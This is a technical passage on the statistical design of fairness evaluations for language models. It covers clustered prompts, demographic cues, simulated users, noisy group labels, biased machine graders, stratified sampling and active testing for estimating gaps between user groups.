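Prompts from a minority group often come from a few websites or volunteers, while those from the majority come from thousands of users. Suppose both groups have pass rates near 50%, each majority prompt has its own source, and each minority source supplies ten prompts, with a within-source correlation of $\rho = 0.3$. The minority's design effect is then 3.7, and the minority should get 66% of the prompts. With 1,000 prompts in total, switching from an equal split to this one lowers the standard error of the gap from 4.8 points to 4.6. Keeping the equal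 split but taking five prompts from each of 100 minority sources, instead of ten from each of 50, lowers it to 4.0 points.

The rule assumes that additional prompts come from additional sources. If the number of sources is fixed, the variance of a group's average is

$$\frac{\rho s^2}{J} + \frac{(1-\rho)s^2}{n},$$

and more prompts reduce only the second term. The best split then uses $s_k\sqrt{1-\rho_k}$, which gives the clustered group fewer prompts. With 50 minority sources and no way to find more, the minority should get 46% of the prompts. Giving it 66% would raise the standard error to 5.0 points.

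Trial designers have worked on the same problem for trials that assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, derive the best shares of clusters and individuals for each arm. If the arms differ only in their intraclass correlation, the arm with the higher correlation should get more than half of the clusters. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* covers trials with clustering in only one arm, such as group therapy compared with individual care. When the correlation is unknown, it provides designs that guarantee a chosen power across a plausible range of values. An evaluator with one clustered group could likewise plan for the highest plausible $\rho$.

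Groups can also differ in how consistently a model responds to them. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) found that responses to questions with the same meaning varied more within some demographic subgroups than within others. A pilot with enough sources should therefore estimate the variance and intraclass correlation separately for each group.

### A trial result in which the correlation drops out

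The closest result in trial design is for trials that randomize whole clusters, such as clinics, and compare a treatment's effect between two kinds of patient. *Intra-Class Correlation Coefficient Ignorable Clustered Randomized Trials for Detecting Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Yang, Diniz and colleagues, 2025) shows that investigators can ignore the intraclass correlation if every cluster has the same mix of patients.

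Their model adds one random effect for each clinic, which raises or lowers the outcomes of all its patients equally. Suppose there are $J$ clinics with $m$ patients each, a share $w$ of the clinics gets the treatment, and a share $\theta$ of the patients belongs to one subgroup. For a large number of clinics, the variance of the interaction is about

$$\frac{s^2}{Jm\,\theta(1-\theta)\,w(1-w)}\cdot\frac{(1-\rho)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{1+(m-2)\rho-(m-1)\rho_x\rho}.$$

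Here $\rho_x$ is the correlation in subgroup membership between two patients of the same clinic. If every clinic treats only one kind of patient, $\rho_x$ is 1 and the second fraction becomes the ordinary design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$. If every clinic has exactly the same mix, $\rho_x$ is $-1/(m-1)$, because picking one woman leaves slightly fewer women among the rest. The denominator then equals $1+(m-1)\rho$ and cancels the bracket above it. What remains is

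$$\frac{s^2(1-\rho)}{Jm\,\theta(1-\theta)\,w(1-w)} = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Jm\,\theta(1-\theta)\,w(1-w)},$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance between patients within a clinic. The differences between clinics have disappeared. With equal subgroups and equal arms, the variance is $16\sigma_e^2/(Jm)$, the same form as for an interaction with independent observations.

This is because the investigator can compare the two kinds of patient within each clinic, where anything particular to the clinic affects both. Most of the benefit comes simply from having both kinds in every clinic. With ten patients per clinic and $\rho = 0.5$, the second fraction is 5.5 if each clinic treats only one kind, 0.55 if the mix is random and 0.50 if every clinic has the same mix.

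Investigators can then make the estimate as precise as they like by enrolling more patients at the same clinics. That doesn't work for the average treatment effect, because differences between clinics set a lower limit on the variance of its estimate. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, raising the intraclass correlation from 0.05 to 0.95 did not change the precision of the interaction estimate.

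In an AI evaluation, each base prompt corresponds to a clinic, the answers to it are the patients, and its two versions, one for each group of users, are the subgroups. The treatment is whatever differs between base prompts, such as the model that answers them. Each of two models might answer half of the prompts, always in both versions. Running both versions equally often gives every prompt the same subgroup mix, so the prompt effect $b_p$ cancels out of the difference between the two models' gaps. An evaluator can keep the mix exactly equal by rerunning failed queries, but a trial can't replace patients who drop out.

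But Yang and colleagues' model has no group-by-prompt effect. If some prompts are harder for one group in particular, answers to the same version of a prompt resemble each other more than answers to its two versions do. Comparing the versions within a prompt doesn't remove this. For $J$ base prompts with $m$ answers each, half to each version, the variance becomes

$$\frac{16\sigma_e^2}{Jm} + \frac{8\sigma_c^2}{J}.$$

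The second term doesn't shrink with more answers per prompt, and it makes the result depend on the correlations again. If $\rho_1$ is the correlation between two answers to the same version and $\rho_2$ the correlation between answers to different versions, then $\sigma_c^2 = s^2(\rho_1-\rho_2)$. In the earlier example these correlations are 0.50 and 0.42. With 200 prompts and 20 answers to each, Yang and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference between the two models' gaps, but the true standard error is 3.6 points. More answers per prompt could never reduce the true standard error below 2.8 points.

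Other work on cluster trials doesn't yet provide a ready-made formula for such cases. *A tutorial on conducting sample size and power calculations* (Baumann, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) uses the same basic model and leaves treatment effects that vary randomly between clusters to future research, possibly with simulations. Yang and colleagues also derive their result for continuous outcomes and warn that it may not hold for pass/fail ones. An evaluator can check the main assumption by piloting a few answers to each version of a prompt. If the estimate of $\sigma_c^2$ is clearly above zero, the remaining budget is better spent on new prompts than on more answers to the same ones.

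## Checking that the prompts represent the groups

Evaluators often write prompts to stand for demographic groups, whereas a clinical trial enrolls members of the groups it compares. If the prompts misrepresent a group, testing more of them doesn't correct the error. Suppose this biases the measured gap by 5 percentage points. With 1,000 independent items split equally between two groups and pass rates near 50%, the 95% confidence interval contains the true gap only about 65% of the time. With 10,000 items it almost never does, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

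### The mix of requests

Suppose a model answers 90% of coding requests and 70% of health requests correctly, regardless of who asks. Group A's requests are 80% coding and 20% health, while group B's are 40% coding and 60% health. The model then answers 86% of A's requests correctly and 78% of B's, and this 8-point gap comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of requests.

This raw gap is the right figure for what users experience. Group B gets more wrong answers, and the developer could narrow the gap by improving the health answers. The adjusted gap, which is zero here, compares the groups on a common mix of requests, a method statisticians call standardization. It shows whether the model handles the same kind of request equally well for both groups. It is also the safer figure when the mix in the test set results from how the evaluator happened to collect the prompts.

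The choice of common mix affects the adjusted gap if the gap differs between prompt types. Suppose the model is 10 points worse for group B than for group A on health prompts and equally good for both groups on coding prompts. The adjusted gap is 2 points with A's mix and 6 points with B's. The evaluator should therefore choose the mix before seeing any results and report the gap for each type.

Adjustment changes how to split the test items within a group. If type $t$ has weight $w_t$ in the common mix, the variance of group $g$'s adjusted pass rate is

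$$\sum_t \frac{w_t^2 s_{gt}^2}{n_{gt}},$$

and the best split is $n_{gt} \propto w_t s_{gt}$. In the example, a common mix of 60% coding and 40% health leads to almost equal numbers of the two types, because health answers vary more. With 500 items per group, the standard error of the adjusted gap is 2.3 points. If each group's items follow its own mix instead, it is 2.6 points. It would rise to 4.1 if health made up only 5% of A's requests, because 25 items would then carry 40% of the weight.

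An evaluator who knows each group's actual mix of prompts, for example from usage logs, can also estimate the raw gap from the same answers. Reweighting the nearly equal split to match the two actual mixes gives an estimate with a standard error of 2.5 points.

Sorting requests into types introduces its own errors, which can greatly distort a comparison within one topic. If a classifier mislabels 10% of coding requests as health and 10% of health requests as coding, adjusting for its labels still leaves about 3.3 of the 8 points. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (Prost, Awasthi and colleagues) derives limits on this distortion, given the classifier's precision and recall.

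### What an adjusted gap can hide

Whether adjustment is appropriate depends on why the groups differ. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work this out for models that predict a yes/no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. They use causal graphs to describe several ways in which groups can differ:

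- Under covariate shift, the groups have different inputs, but the same input has the same chance of each outcome in every group. Adjusting for the inputs then removes the gap, as long as the model doesn't use group membership.
- Under outcome shift, the same input has different chances in different groups, for example because of an unrecorded cause of the disease. Adjusting for the inputs doesn't generally remove the gap.
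- Under label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. The evaluator has to adjust for the outcome instead, and this works only if the model doesn't use group membership.

In all of their settings, even the best possible predictor can perform better for some groups than for others, so a gap is weak evidence of a badly built model. They recommend reporting adjusted results alongside the usual ones. To do this, they reweight the whole population to match one group's mix and compare the result with that group's own performance. In the coding and health example, reweighting the population to B's mix gives a pass rate of 78%, the same as group B's own.

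In two prediction tasks based on US census data, the inputs explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups for income than for enrollment in public health insurance.

But a poor model can pass this check. Under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership has an adjusted gap of zero, including one that does badly on health because its developer collected few health examples. This mostly harms group B, and only the raw gap reflects it. The check also fails when the groups have almost no types of request in common, because the inputs then identify the group and seem to explain any difference. If the outcome affects which requests enter the test set, for instance because dissatisfied users leave before rating an answer, neither gap is reliable without assumptions about how requests were selected.

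The evaluator should avoid adjusting for differences that contribute to the performance gap. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens found that prompts in less fluent English get worse answers, so comparing native and non-native speakers at equal fluency would remove much of the disadvantage the evaluator wants to measure.

The mix of topics matters in real conversations too. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added the same advice questions to the end of conversations from two datasets whose participants had reported their demographics. The average answers differed little between groups. Where differences were significant, the most distinct groups got different answers to at most two of the 50 questions, and their recommended salaries differed by at most \$883. Recommended salaries differed by up to \$20,000 between individual conversations.

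The topic of the earlier conversation was generally the best predictor of the advice. Younger users talked about job searches more often, and those conversations led to lower salary recommendations. Including topic in the regressions reduced the influence of demographic characteristics by about 15%, so topic explained only part of that influence.

### Names, stated identities and dialect

Evaluators who have no prompts from real members of a group usually use a group cue instead. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of cue: a first name, a stated identity, an earlier conversation by a real member of the group, and a rewrite in African American Vernacular English. Its 14.8 million prompts ask for health, salary or legal advice that shouldn't depend on race or gender.

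In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. This also happened in eight of the nine for gender. An evaluator using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

The kind of cue affected the answers more than the group did. Across prompts, the changes caused by Black and white versions of the same cue correlated at 0.98, while those caused by different cues for the same group correlated at 0.66. Three lists of names with little overlap gave almost identical results. Adding more names therefore makes the result for names more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the result for dialect.

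One reason is that models often don't infer the group from a subtle cue. When asked for the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3% of the prompts that stated it, 9.7% of those written in dialect and under 2% of those that included an earlier conversation. But a model can also react to wording without inferring the group. OLMo-2, a small open model, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models.

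In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with seven models and 1,666 questions. They tested for differences by gender, race and age on each of eight tasks, for a total of 24 combinations. Names in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) produced significant differences in one combination, users stating their identity in 20, and real past conversations in nine. The significant differences from past conversations exactly matched those from another cue in only two of those nine combinations.

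Past conversations are probably the most realistic of these cues, but they are hard to interpret. Weeber and colleagues used five conversations per group and didn't control the topics, which could explain some of the differences. Explicit statements are easier to interpret but probably exaggerate the differences that most users experience, since people rarely state their race before asking a question.

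In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026), six models filled in blanks by choosing between two first names. Over 300,000 responses, their preferences depended heavily on the surrounding sentence.

Rewriting prompts in a dialect can exaggerate how people write, as in the worst-case test of Indian English by Chen and colleagues. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which the rewritten text has too few dialect features. Its rewriting rules came from spoken conversation but were used on formal prose from a language model, where they applied only 22 to 62% as often as in real speech. In a small test, asking the model for colloquial sentences raised this figure from 39% to about 80%. An evaluator can make the same comparison by counting dialect features in the rewritten prompts and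 in a sample from real speakers.

### Simulated users

In longer tasks, a language model can play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers were more cooperative and gave more information at once. Of the human messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Asking one simulator to behave more like a person made some of its habits more realistic but its success rates less accurate. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found large differences between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing.

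An error that raises every group's success rate equally doesn't change the gap, so it matters whether simulators misrepresent some groups more than others. The study by Seshadri and colleagues suggests that they do. Everyone's tasks came from the same pool of 18, so the mix of requests can't explain much of the 11-point gap between speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points. The standard simulator had no dialect or age, so it produced one set of success rates for everyone and could not have revealed either gap.

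Conversations with simulated users also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues sampled 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62% of the failures to the user in the real conversations, compared with 40% in the simulated ones. A developer who relies on simulated users could therefore miss misunderstandings that cause many real failures.

### The case for swapping cues

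Swapping the cue in an otherwise identical request remains the best way to learn how a model responds to that cue. If a model recommends a lower salary because the user says she is a woman, that is a defect however many users mention their gender. The method is also inexpensive, works for groups that are hard to recruit and gives more precise results because the two versions share a prompt.

Stating an identity in the prompt gives the cleanest comparison because it changes little else. Signaling identity through dialect is more realistic but also changes grammar, vocabulary and formality. An evaluator can use both to see whether a difference appears with both signals or only one. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) tests both signals for each of three identities on four topics.

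Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues, because a pooled average hides disagreement between cues. If rewriting requests in a dialect lowers accuracy by 6 points, the evaluator should describe this as an effect of the rewriting. Claiming that the model is 6 points less accurate for speakers of the dialect requires evidence from prompts those speakers wrote.

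### Wrong group labels

Real prompts can also be assigned to the wrong group when the evaluator doesn't know for certain who wrote them. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) lists several reasons for wrong labels: people may not answer truthfully about religion or sexual orientation, classifiers make mistakes, and a zip code is only a rough indicator of social class.

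Suppose 10% of the people in each labeled group belong to the other one. If the true pass rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$, the observed gap is

$$(0.9p_A + 0.1p_B) - (0.9p_B + 0.1p_A) = 0.8\,(p_A - p_B).$$

The observed gap is $1-e_A-e_B$ times the true gap, where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the shares of wrong labels in the two labeled groups. If those shares add up to 0.2, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8 points, and detecting it as reliably as with correct labels takes $1/0.8^2$, or about 1.6, times as many items. Dividing the observed gap by 0.8 corrects the estimate, but it also divides the standard error by 0.8, so it doesn't restore the lost precision.

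These shares can be much higher than the classifier's error rate. Suppose a minority makes up 7% of users and a classifier labels 90% of each group correctly. Only 40% of the people it labels as minority belong to that group, and the rest are misclassified members of the much larger majority. The observed gap shrinks to about 40% of the true one, and the evaluator needs more than six times as many items, so asking people directly which group they belong to helps a lot.

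Inferring a user's group from a conversation works poorly. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, to guess seven characteristics of users from about 7,500 real conversations. It beat always guessing the most common category for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Synthetic conversations can make this task look easier than it is. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), annotators doubted or rejected far more of the user attributes that a model extracted from real conversations than of those it extracted from synthetic ones.

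Some classifiers give probabilities, such as a 90% chance that a person belongs to group A. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) describes a common estimator that counts each person toward every group in proportion to these probabilities. This keeps the uncertainty but still mixes the groups. If half the people have a 90% probability of being in A and the other half have 10%, the weighted gap is only 64% of the true one, which is worse than using the most likely label. Regressing the pass/fail outcome on the probability does better, and the slope equals the true gap if the probabilities are accurate and their errors are unrelated to performance.

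Dividing by 0.8 also depends on that last condition, which often doesn't hold. A dialect classifier mostly recognizes people who use many dialect features, and a model may perform worst for those people. In that case, the labels exaggerate the gap for the whole group instead of shrinking it.

The evaluator can check the labels by asking a random sample of people in each labeled group which group they belong to. With 200 answers per group and 10% wrong labels, the correction factor of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03. For a true gap of 10 points, this adds only about 0.4 points of uncertainty. The evaluator can also use the sample to check whether pass rates differ between correctly and incorrectly labeled people.

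### Graders who treat groups differently

Errors in grading can create a gap where none exists. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a machine grader by its sensitivity $q_1$, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true pass rate is $p$, the grader reports on average

$$q_1p + (1-q_0)(1-p).$$

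If the grader is equally accurate for both groups, the measured gap shrinks by the factor $q_1+q_0-1$, much as it does with wrong group labels. If its accuracy differs between groups, it can create a false gap. Suppose the model passes 80% for both groups, and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers for one group and 85% for the other. If the grader rejects 90% of wrong answers for both, the reported pass rates are 78% and 70%, a false gap of 8 points.

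*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) warns that even labels that are 95% accurate can bias a result if the errors are related to what the researcher is studying. With 95% accuracy in each group, the measured gap in pass rates can be off by up to 10 percentage points, if every error raises the pass rate in one group and lowers it in the other.

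Several studies have found errors of this kind:

- In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), language models graded the same content in different languages. The scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. An evaluator comparing Hindi with Spanish could miss a real disadvantage for Hindi speakers.
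- In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models gave essays with informal or non-native phrasing lower scores than people did. The bias was much smaller for mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check.
- *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier test by Liu, Qi and Lu on 880 English essays. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was more lenient than human raters toward all four language groups, and most lenient toward German speakers.

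*Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no such bias in systems that score science answers when the training data included about 1,000 or 30,000 responses from English learners. It found possible problems when the data included about 200.

Most of this research is about grading what people wrote. An AI evaluation grades the model's answers, which may be in standard English whatever the user's dialect, so the bias could be smaller. But graders usually see the request too. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found larger scoring errors for non-native writers than for native writers when the grader correctly guessed their language background, but not when it guessed wrong. It therefore makes sense to hide the user's dialect from the grader. If a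 request exists in two dialects, the evaluator can show the grader the standard version with both answers.

Human graders need the same check, because someone who doesn't know a dialect may misjudge whether an answer addressed the request. Automatic checks aren't always neutral either. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check were successful.

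To compare a machine grader's accuracy between groups, the evaluator needs trusted human labels for each group. With 200 correct answers per group, the difference between sensitivities of 95% and 85% has a standard error of about 3 points, which is small enough for the evaluator to detect the difference. The evaluator can also use these labels to correct the machine's scores.

### Dividing money between prompts and real users

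Cued prompts and simulated users are cheap, but their error doesn't shrink as the test grows. Suppose the gap they measure typically differs from the real one by $\beta$, in either direction. A gap measured with $n$ observations, divided equally between two groups, has a sampling variance of $V/n$, where $V$ is about 1 at pass rates near 50%. The evaluator then combines the cheap estimate with one from real users, giving each a weight inversely proportional to its expected squared error. If a cheap observation costs $C_s$ and one from a real user costs $C_h$, the best number of cheap observations is

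$$n = \frac{V}{\beta^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{C_h}{C_s}} - 1\right).$$

This number doesn't depend on the budget. Once the evaluator has bought that many cheap observations, all remaining money should go to real users.

Suppose a simulated conversation costs \$0.10, a real one costs \$5, and $\beta$ is 5 points. The best number of simulated conversations is about 2,430, for a total of \$243. The table shows what a budget of \$3,000 can achieve.

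| Simulated conversations | Real conversations | Typical error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 15,000 | 300 | 3.8 |
| 2,430 | 551 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 600 | 4.1 |

If $\beta$ were 10 points, about 600 simulated conversations would be enough. If it were 2 points, the evaluator should spend about half the budget on simulation, and real users would barely improve the estimate. The evaluator has to guess $\beta$ from earlier comparisons of simulated and real users, and the results of Seshadri and colleagues are a reason not to guess low. If each person has several conversations, $C_h$ should include the design effect.

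Research on simulated survey participants supports spending most of the money on people. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives an example in which an all-human experiment would cost \$16,000. Combining human and simulated responses would cost about \$4,006, with \$4,000 paying for 500 human responses to calibrate the model and \$6 for 3,246 simulated ones. *Large Language Models* (2024) argues that simulated responses can replace people only if they contain no error, and recommends collecting at least some real ones. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) also prefer using human data to correct simulations statistically over trying to make simulations interchangeable with people.

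The validation sample should cover the range of the full test. Zhou, Sun and colleagues advise comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that includes every domain and both easy and hard cases. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) divides human responses among survey questions according to how much variance the model's predictions leave unexplained, as estimated from past data. An evaluator can do the same across groups by recruiting more people from those that simulators have represented worst. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulators did worst at representing speakers of African American Vernacular English and, among participants under 35, also Indian participants.

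## Using cheap scores and active selection to save labels and queries

Once each group has its quota, the evaluator still has to choose which of the group's items to label or query. Cheap machine scores can guide this choice and can also make the final estimate more precise.

### Sorting each group's items by predicted difficulty

Suppose a model's error rate in one group is 20%, and the evaluator can pay people to check 400 of the group's answers. A cheap predictor, such as another language model that grades every answer, sorts the answers into three strata. The easy stratum contains 60% of the answers and has an error rate of 5%. The medium stratum contains 30% and has an error rate of 30%. The hard stratum contains 10% and has an error rate of 80%.

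A simple random sample might include too many hard items by chance, which would make the model look worse than it is. The evaluator can prevent this by taking exactly 240 easy, 120 medium and 40 hard items. Only the variation within strata then contributes to the variance of the estimate:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h W_h s_h^2.$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of the group's items in stratum $h$, and $s_h$ is the standard deviation of outcomes there. In the example, the standard error falls from 2.0 to 1.6 points. A simple random sample would need about 595 labels for the same precision. A bad predictor doesn't bias the result, because the estimate uses only human labels.

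*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) shows that proportional sampling from large strata is never less precise than simple random sampling. The researchers recommend forming the strata by clustering items by their predicted accuracy, and they tested this with ten strata on an image classifier across many datasets. The mean squared error fell by a factor of ten on some datasets and hardly changed on others. On one dataset without a gain, the predicted accuracies for right and wrong answers mostly overlapped.

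To measure a gap, the evaluator should stratify within each group, which can change the best split between groups. In the formula for that split, $s_k$ becomes the square root of the within-stratum variance, so in the example it falls from 0.40 to 0.33. If the predictor works this well for the majority but is useless for a minority with the same error rate, the minority should get 55% of the labels.

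Stratification reduces the number of labels needed, but it can't make up for having too few prompts. With only 300 prompts from a group and an error rate of 20%, the estimated error rate for the group's users has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, even if people check every answer.

### Correcting machine scores with human labels

The evaluator can also use the machine's grades in the estimate itself. The difference estimator, which machine learning researchers know as prediction-powered inference, adjusts the human average for how the labeled items differ from the rest:

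$$\bar y_{\text{labeled}} + b\,(\bar s_{\text{all}} - \bar s_{\text{labeled}}).$$

The $y$ are human labels, the $s$ are machine scores, and $b$ sets the weight on the machine scores. Suppose the machine passes 78% of all answers in a group and 80% of the labeled ones, while people pass 76% of the labeled ones. The labeled sample was slightly too easy, so with $b=1$ the estimate is 74%.

With $b=1$ and machine scores for a very large pool, the sampling error comes only from differences between the machine scores and the human labels. At a pass rate of 80%, human labels alone have a variance of 0.16 per item. If the machine scores differ from the human labels on 10% of answers, equally often in each direction, the variance falls to 0.10. If they differ on 20%, the variance rises to 0.20, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the machine scores or give them a smaller weight.

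To measure a gap, the evaluator must make this correction separately in each group. In the earlier example of a biased grader, the machine reported pass rates of 78% and 70% for two groups that both had a true rate of 80%. Subtracting the machine's average error over all labeled items shifts both rates by the same amount, so the false 8-point gap remains. Correcting the groups separately, by +2 and +10 points, removes the gap.

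Each group therefore needs enough human labels of its own. At 10% disagreement, the standard error of a group's correction is 3.8 points with 70 labels and 1.4 points with 500. The groups can still share the weight $b$, because any value chosen in advance gives an unbiased estimate as long as the averages are computed separately for each group.

### Which step saves the most labels

Stratification and correction use the same scores, so their benefits overlap. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much each adds. They hid the labels in datasets where people had already judged every item, then revealed only the labels for the items each method selected. In their main tests, they labeled a quarter of the items and used ten strata per group.

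The table shows some of the mean squared errors, scaled so that proportional sampling from ten strata without a correction has an error of 1. The correction column uses the best possible linear weights, which an evaluator wouldn't know in practice. In the last column, the machine's scores also determine how many labels each stratum gets.

| Quantity and machine judge | No strata | Ten strata | With the best correction | With score-based quotas |
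|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two groups, Mistral | 1.07 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Gap between two groups, Qwen | 1.16 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Average preference on HelpSteer3, Qwen | 1.62 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy of question-answering system RTR-2 | 2.74 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy of question-answering system RTR + rerank | 1.48 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.51 |

The gap in the first two rows is the difference between how often people prefer GPT-4 models to Claude models and how often they prefer GPT-4 models to GPT-3.5 models. The groups here are opposing models rather than users, but the statistics are the same. Stratification reduced the error in the estimated gap by only 7 to 14%, and no other method helped much.

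Correction with machine scores is much more useful without strata. In the eight preference tests, one simple version reduced the error by 6 to 38% without strata and by less than 1% with ten strata. An evaluator who has already collected a random sample can therefore still benefit from adding the correction afterwards.

Score-based quotas can greatly reduce or increase error. For RTR-2, people gave identical labels to all items within each of the five lowest strata, so moving labels elsewhere halved the error. For another system, the machine's scores indicated near certainty about the answers in the top stratum, so the rule cut that stratum's quota from 25 labels to 5. But people accepted only 77% of those answers, and the error for that system rose by 72%. Fogliato and colleagues found the same problem and fixed it by calibrating the predictions on data that already had labels.

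Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling from five to ten strata, or fewer when the budget is small. Using fewer strata matters when evaluating by group because every group needs its own strata. In one test with four groups and 100 labels, ten strata per group left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each, and using five per group gave a lower error.

### Active testing with a smaller model

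Active testing means choosing which items to label so that a few labels give a precise estimate of performance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a smaller model to predict which questions the tested model will find hard:

1. The smaller model answers every question ten times.
2. The method groups answers with the same meaning and calculates how evenly they spread over these meanings. This is their semantic entropy, which is zero if all ten answers agree.
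3. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size.
4. The number of labels for stratum $h$, which contains $N_h$ questions, is proportional to
$$N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right),$$
where $p_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one.
5. People label a random sample from each stratum, and the estimate weights each stratum by its size.

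The constant 0.75 limits how much the chance of getting a label varies between strata. The square root is never above 0.5, so a question in the hardest stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to get a label as one in the easiest. The evaluator therefore loses little if the smaller model's difficulty estimates are wrong.

One experiment compared this rule with other ways to divide labels among the same strata. It used MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 academic questions, with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model predicting difficulty for a 9-billion-parameter one. The figures are averages over budgets from 50 to 800 labels.

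| Rule for dividing labels among strata | Error relative to simple random sampling |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional to size | 91.4% |
| Proportional to the square root of size | 86.3% |
| Proxy from the smaller model | 83.7% |
| Ideal, with known variances | 82.8% |

The small differences in this table are probably noise. At 100 labels the proxy beat the ideal rule, 80.7% to 85.7%, which must be mostly chance. But the proxy's advantage over proportional quotas is large enough to be real, and it accounts for almost half of the total reduction.

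Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15 to 28% fewer labels than random sampling. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.4 nano predicted difficulty for GPT-5.4, and 22 labels were as good as 30 chosen at random. The experiments covered only questions whose answers a program can parse. The method also needs a cheap model that has difficulty with the same questions as the model being tested.

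More ambitious methods choose individual items and weight each one inversely to its chance of selection. If the model fails on an item that was rated as safe, that failure gets a huge weight. In tests by Liu, Liu and colleagues, two methods of this kind did no better than random sampling. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested RobustASI, a newer method designed to handle bad predictions, on 19 question-answering systems. It beat a version of itself with random selection for 18 of them, but beat proportional sampling from ten strata for only four. An active method should therefore have to beat a stratified sample that uses the same scores.

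### Dividing money between cheap and expensive raters

Machine grades also cost something, so an evaluator may have to divide money between a cheap rater and an expensive one. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best division when the cheap rater scores every item and the expensive one scores a random share $\pi$ of them. Let $V$ be the variance of the expensive ratings and $M$ the average squared difference between the two raters. With costs $c$ for a cheap rating and $C$ for an expensive one, the best share is

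$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c}{C}\cdot\frac{M}{V-M}}.$$

If $M$ is greater than $V\cdot C/(C+c)$, the cheap rater isn't worth using and every item should go to the expensive one.

Suppose a human label costs \$2, a machine grade costs \$0.02, the pass rate is 80%, and the machine disagrees with people on 10% of answers. People should check 13% of the answers. A budget of \$1,000 then pays for about 3,600 machine grades and 460 human labels, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Spending the whole budget on 500 human labels gives a standard error of 1.8 points. If the machine disagreed with people on 16% of answers, its grades would not help with this estimator, even though they would be right 84% of the time.

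The formula assumes an unlimited supply of items, which is often false for a minority group. If the group has only 300 prompts, people can check every answer for \$600, so a machine rater adds nothing.

For a gap, the evaluator should apply the formula to each group separately. Substituting the best share back into the variance also shows how to divide the money between groups when prompts are plentiful. Each group's budget should be proportional to

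$$\sqrt{C M_k} + \sqrt{c\,(V_k - M_k)}.$$

Suppose both groups have a pass rate of 80%, but the automated grader disagrees with human graders on 5% of the majority group's answers and 12% of the minority group's. Humans should then check 7% of the majority group's answers and 17% of the minority group's, and the minority group should get 59% of the budget.

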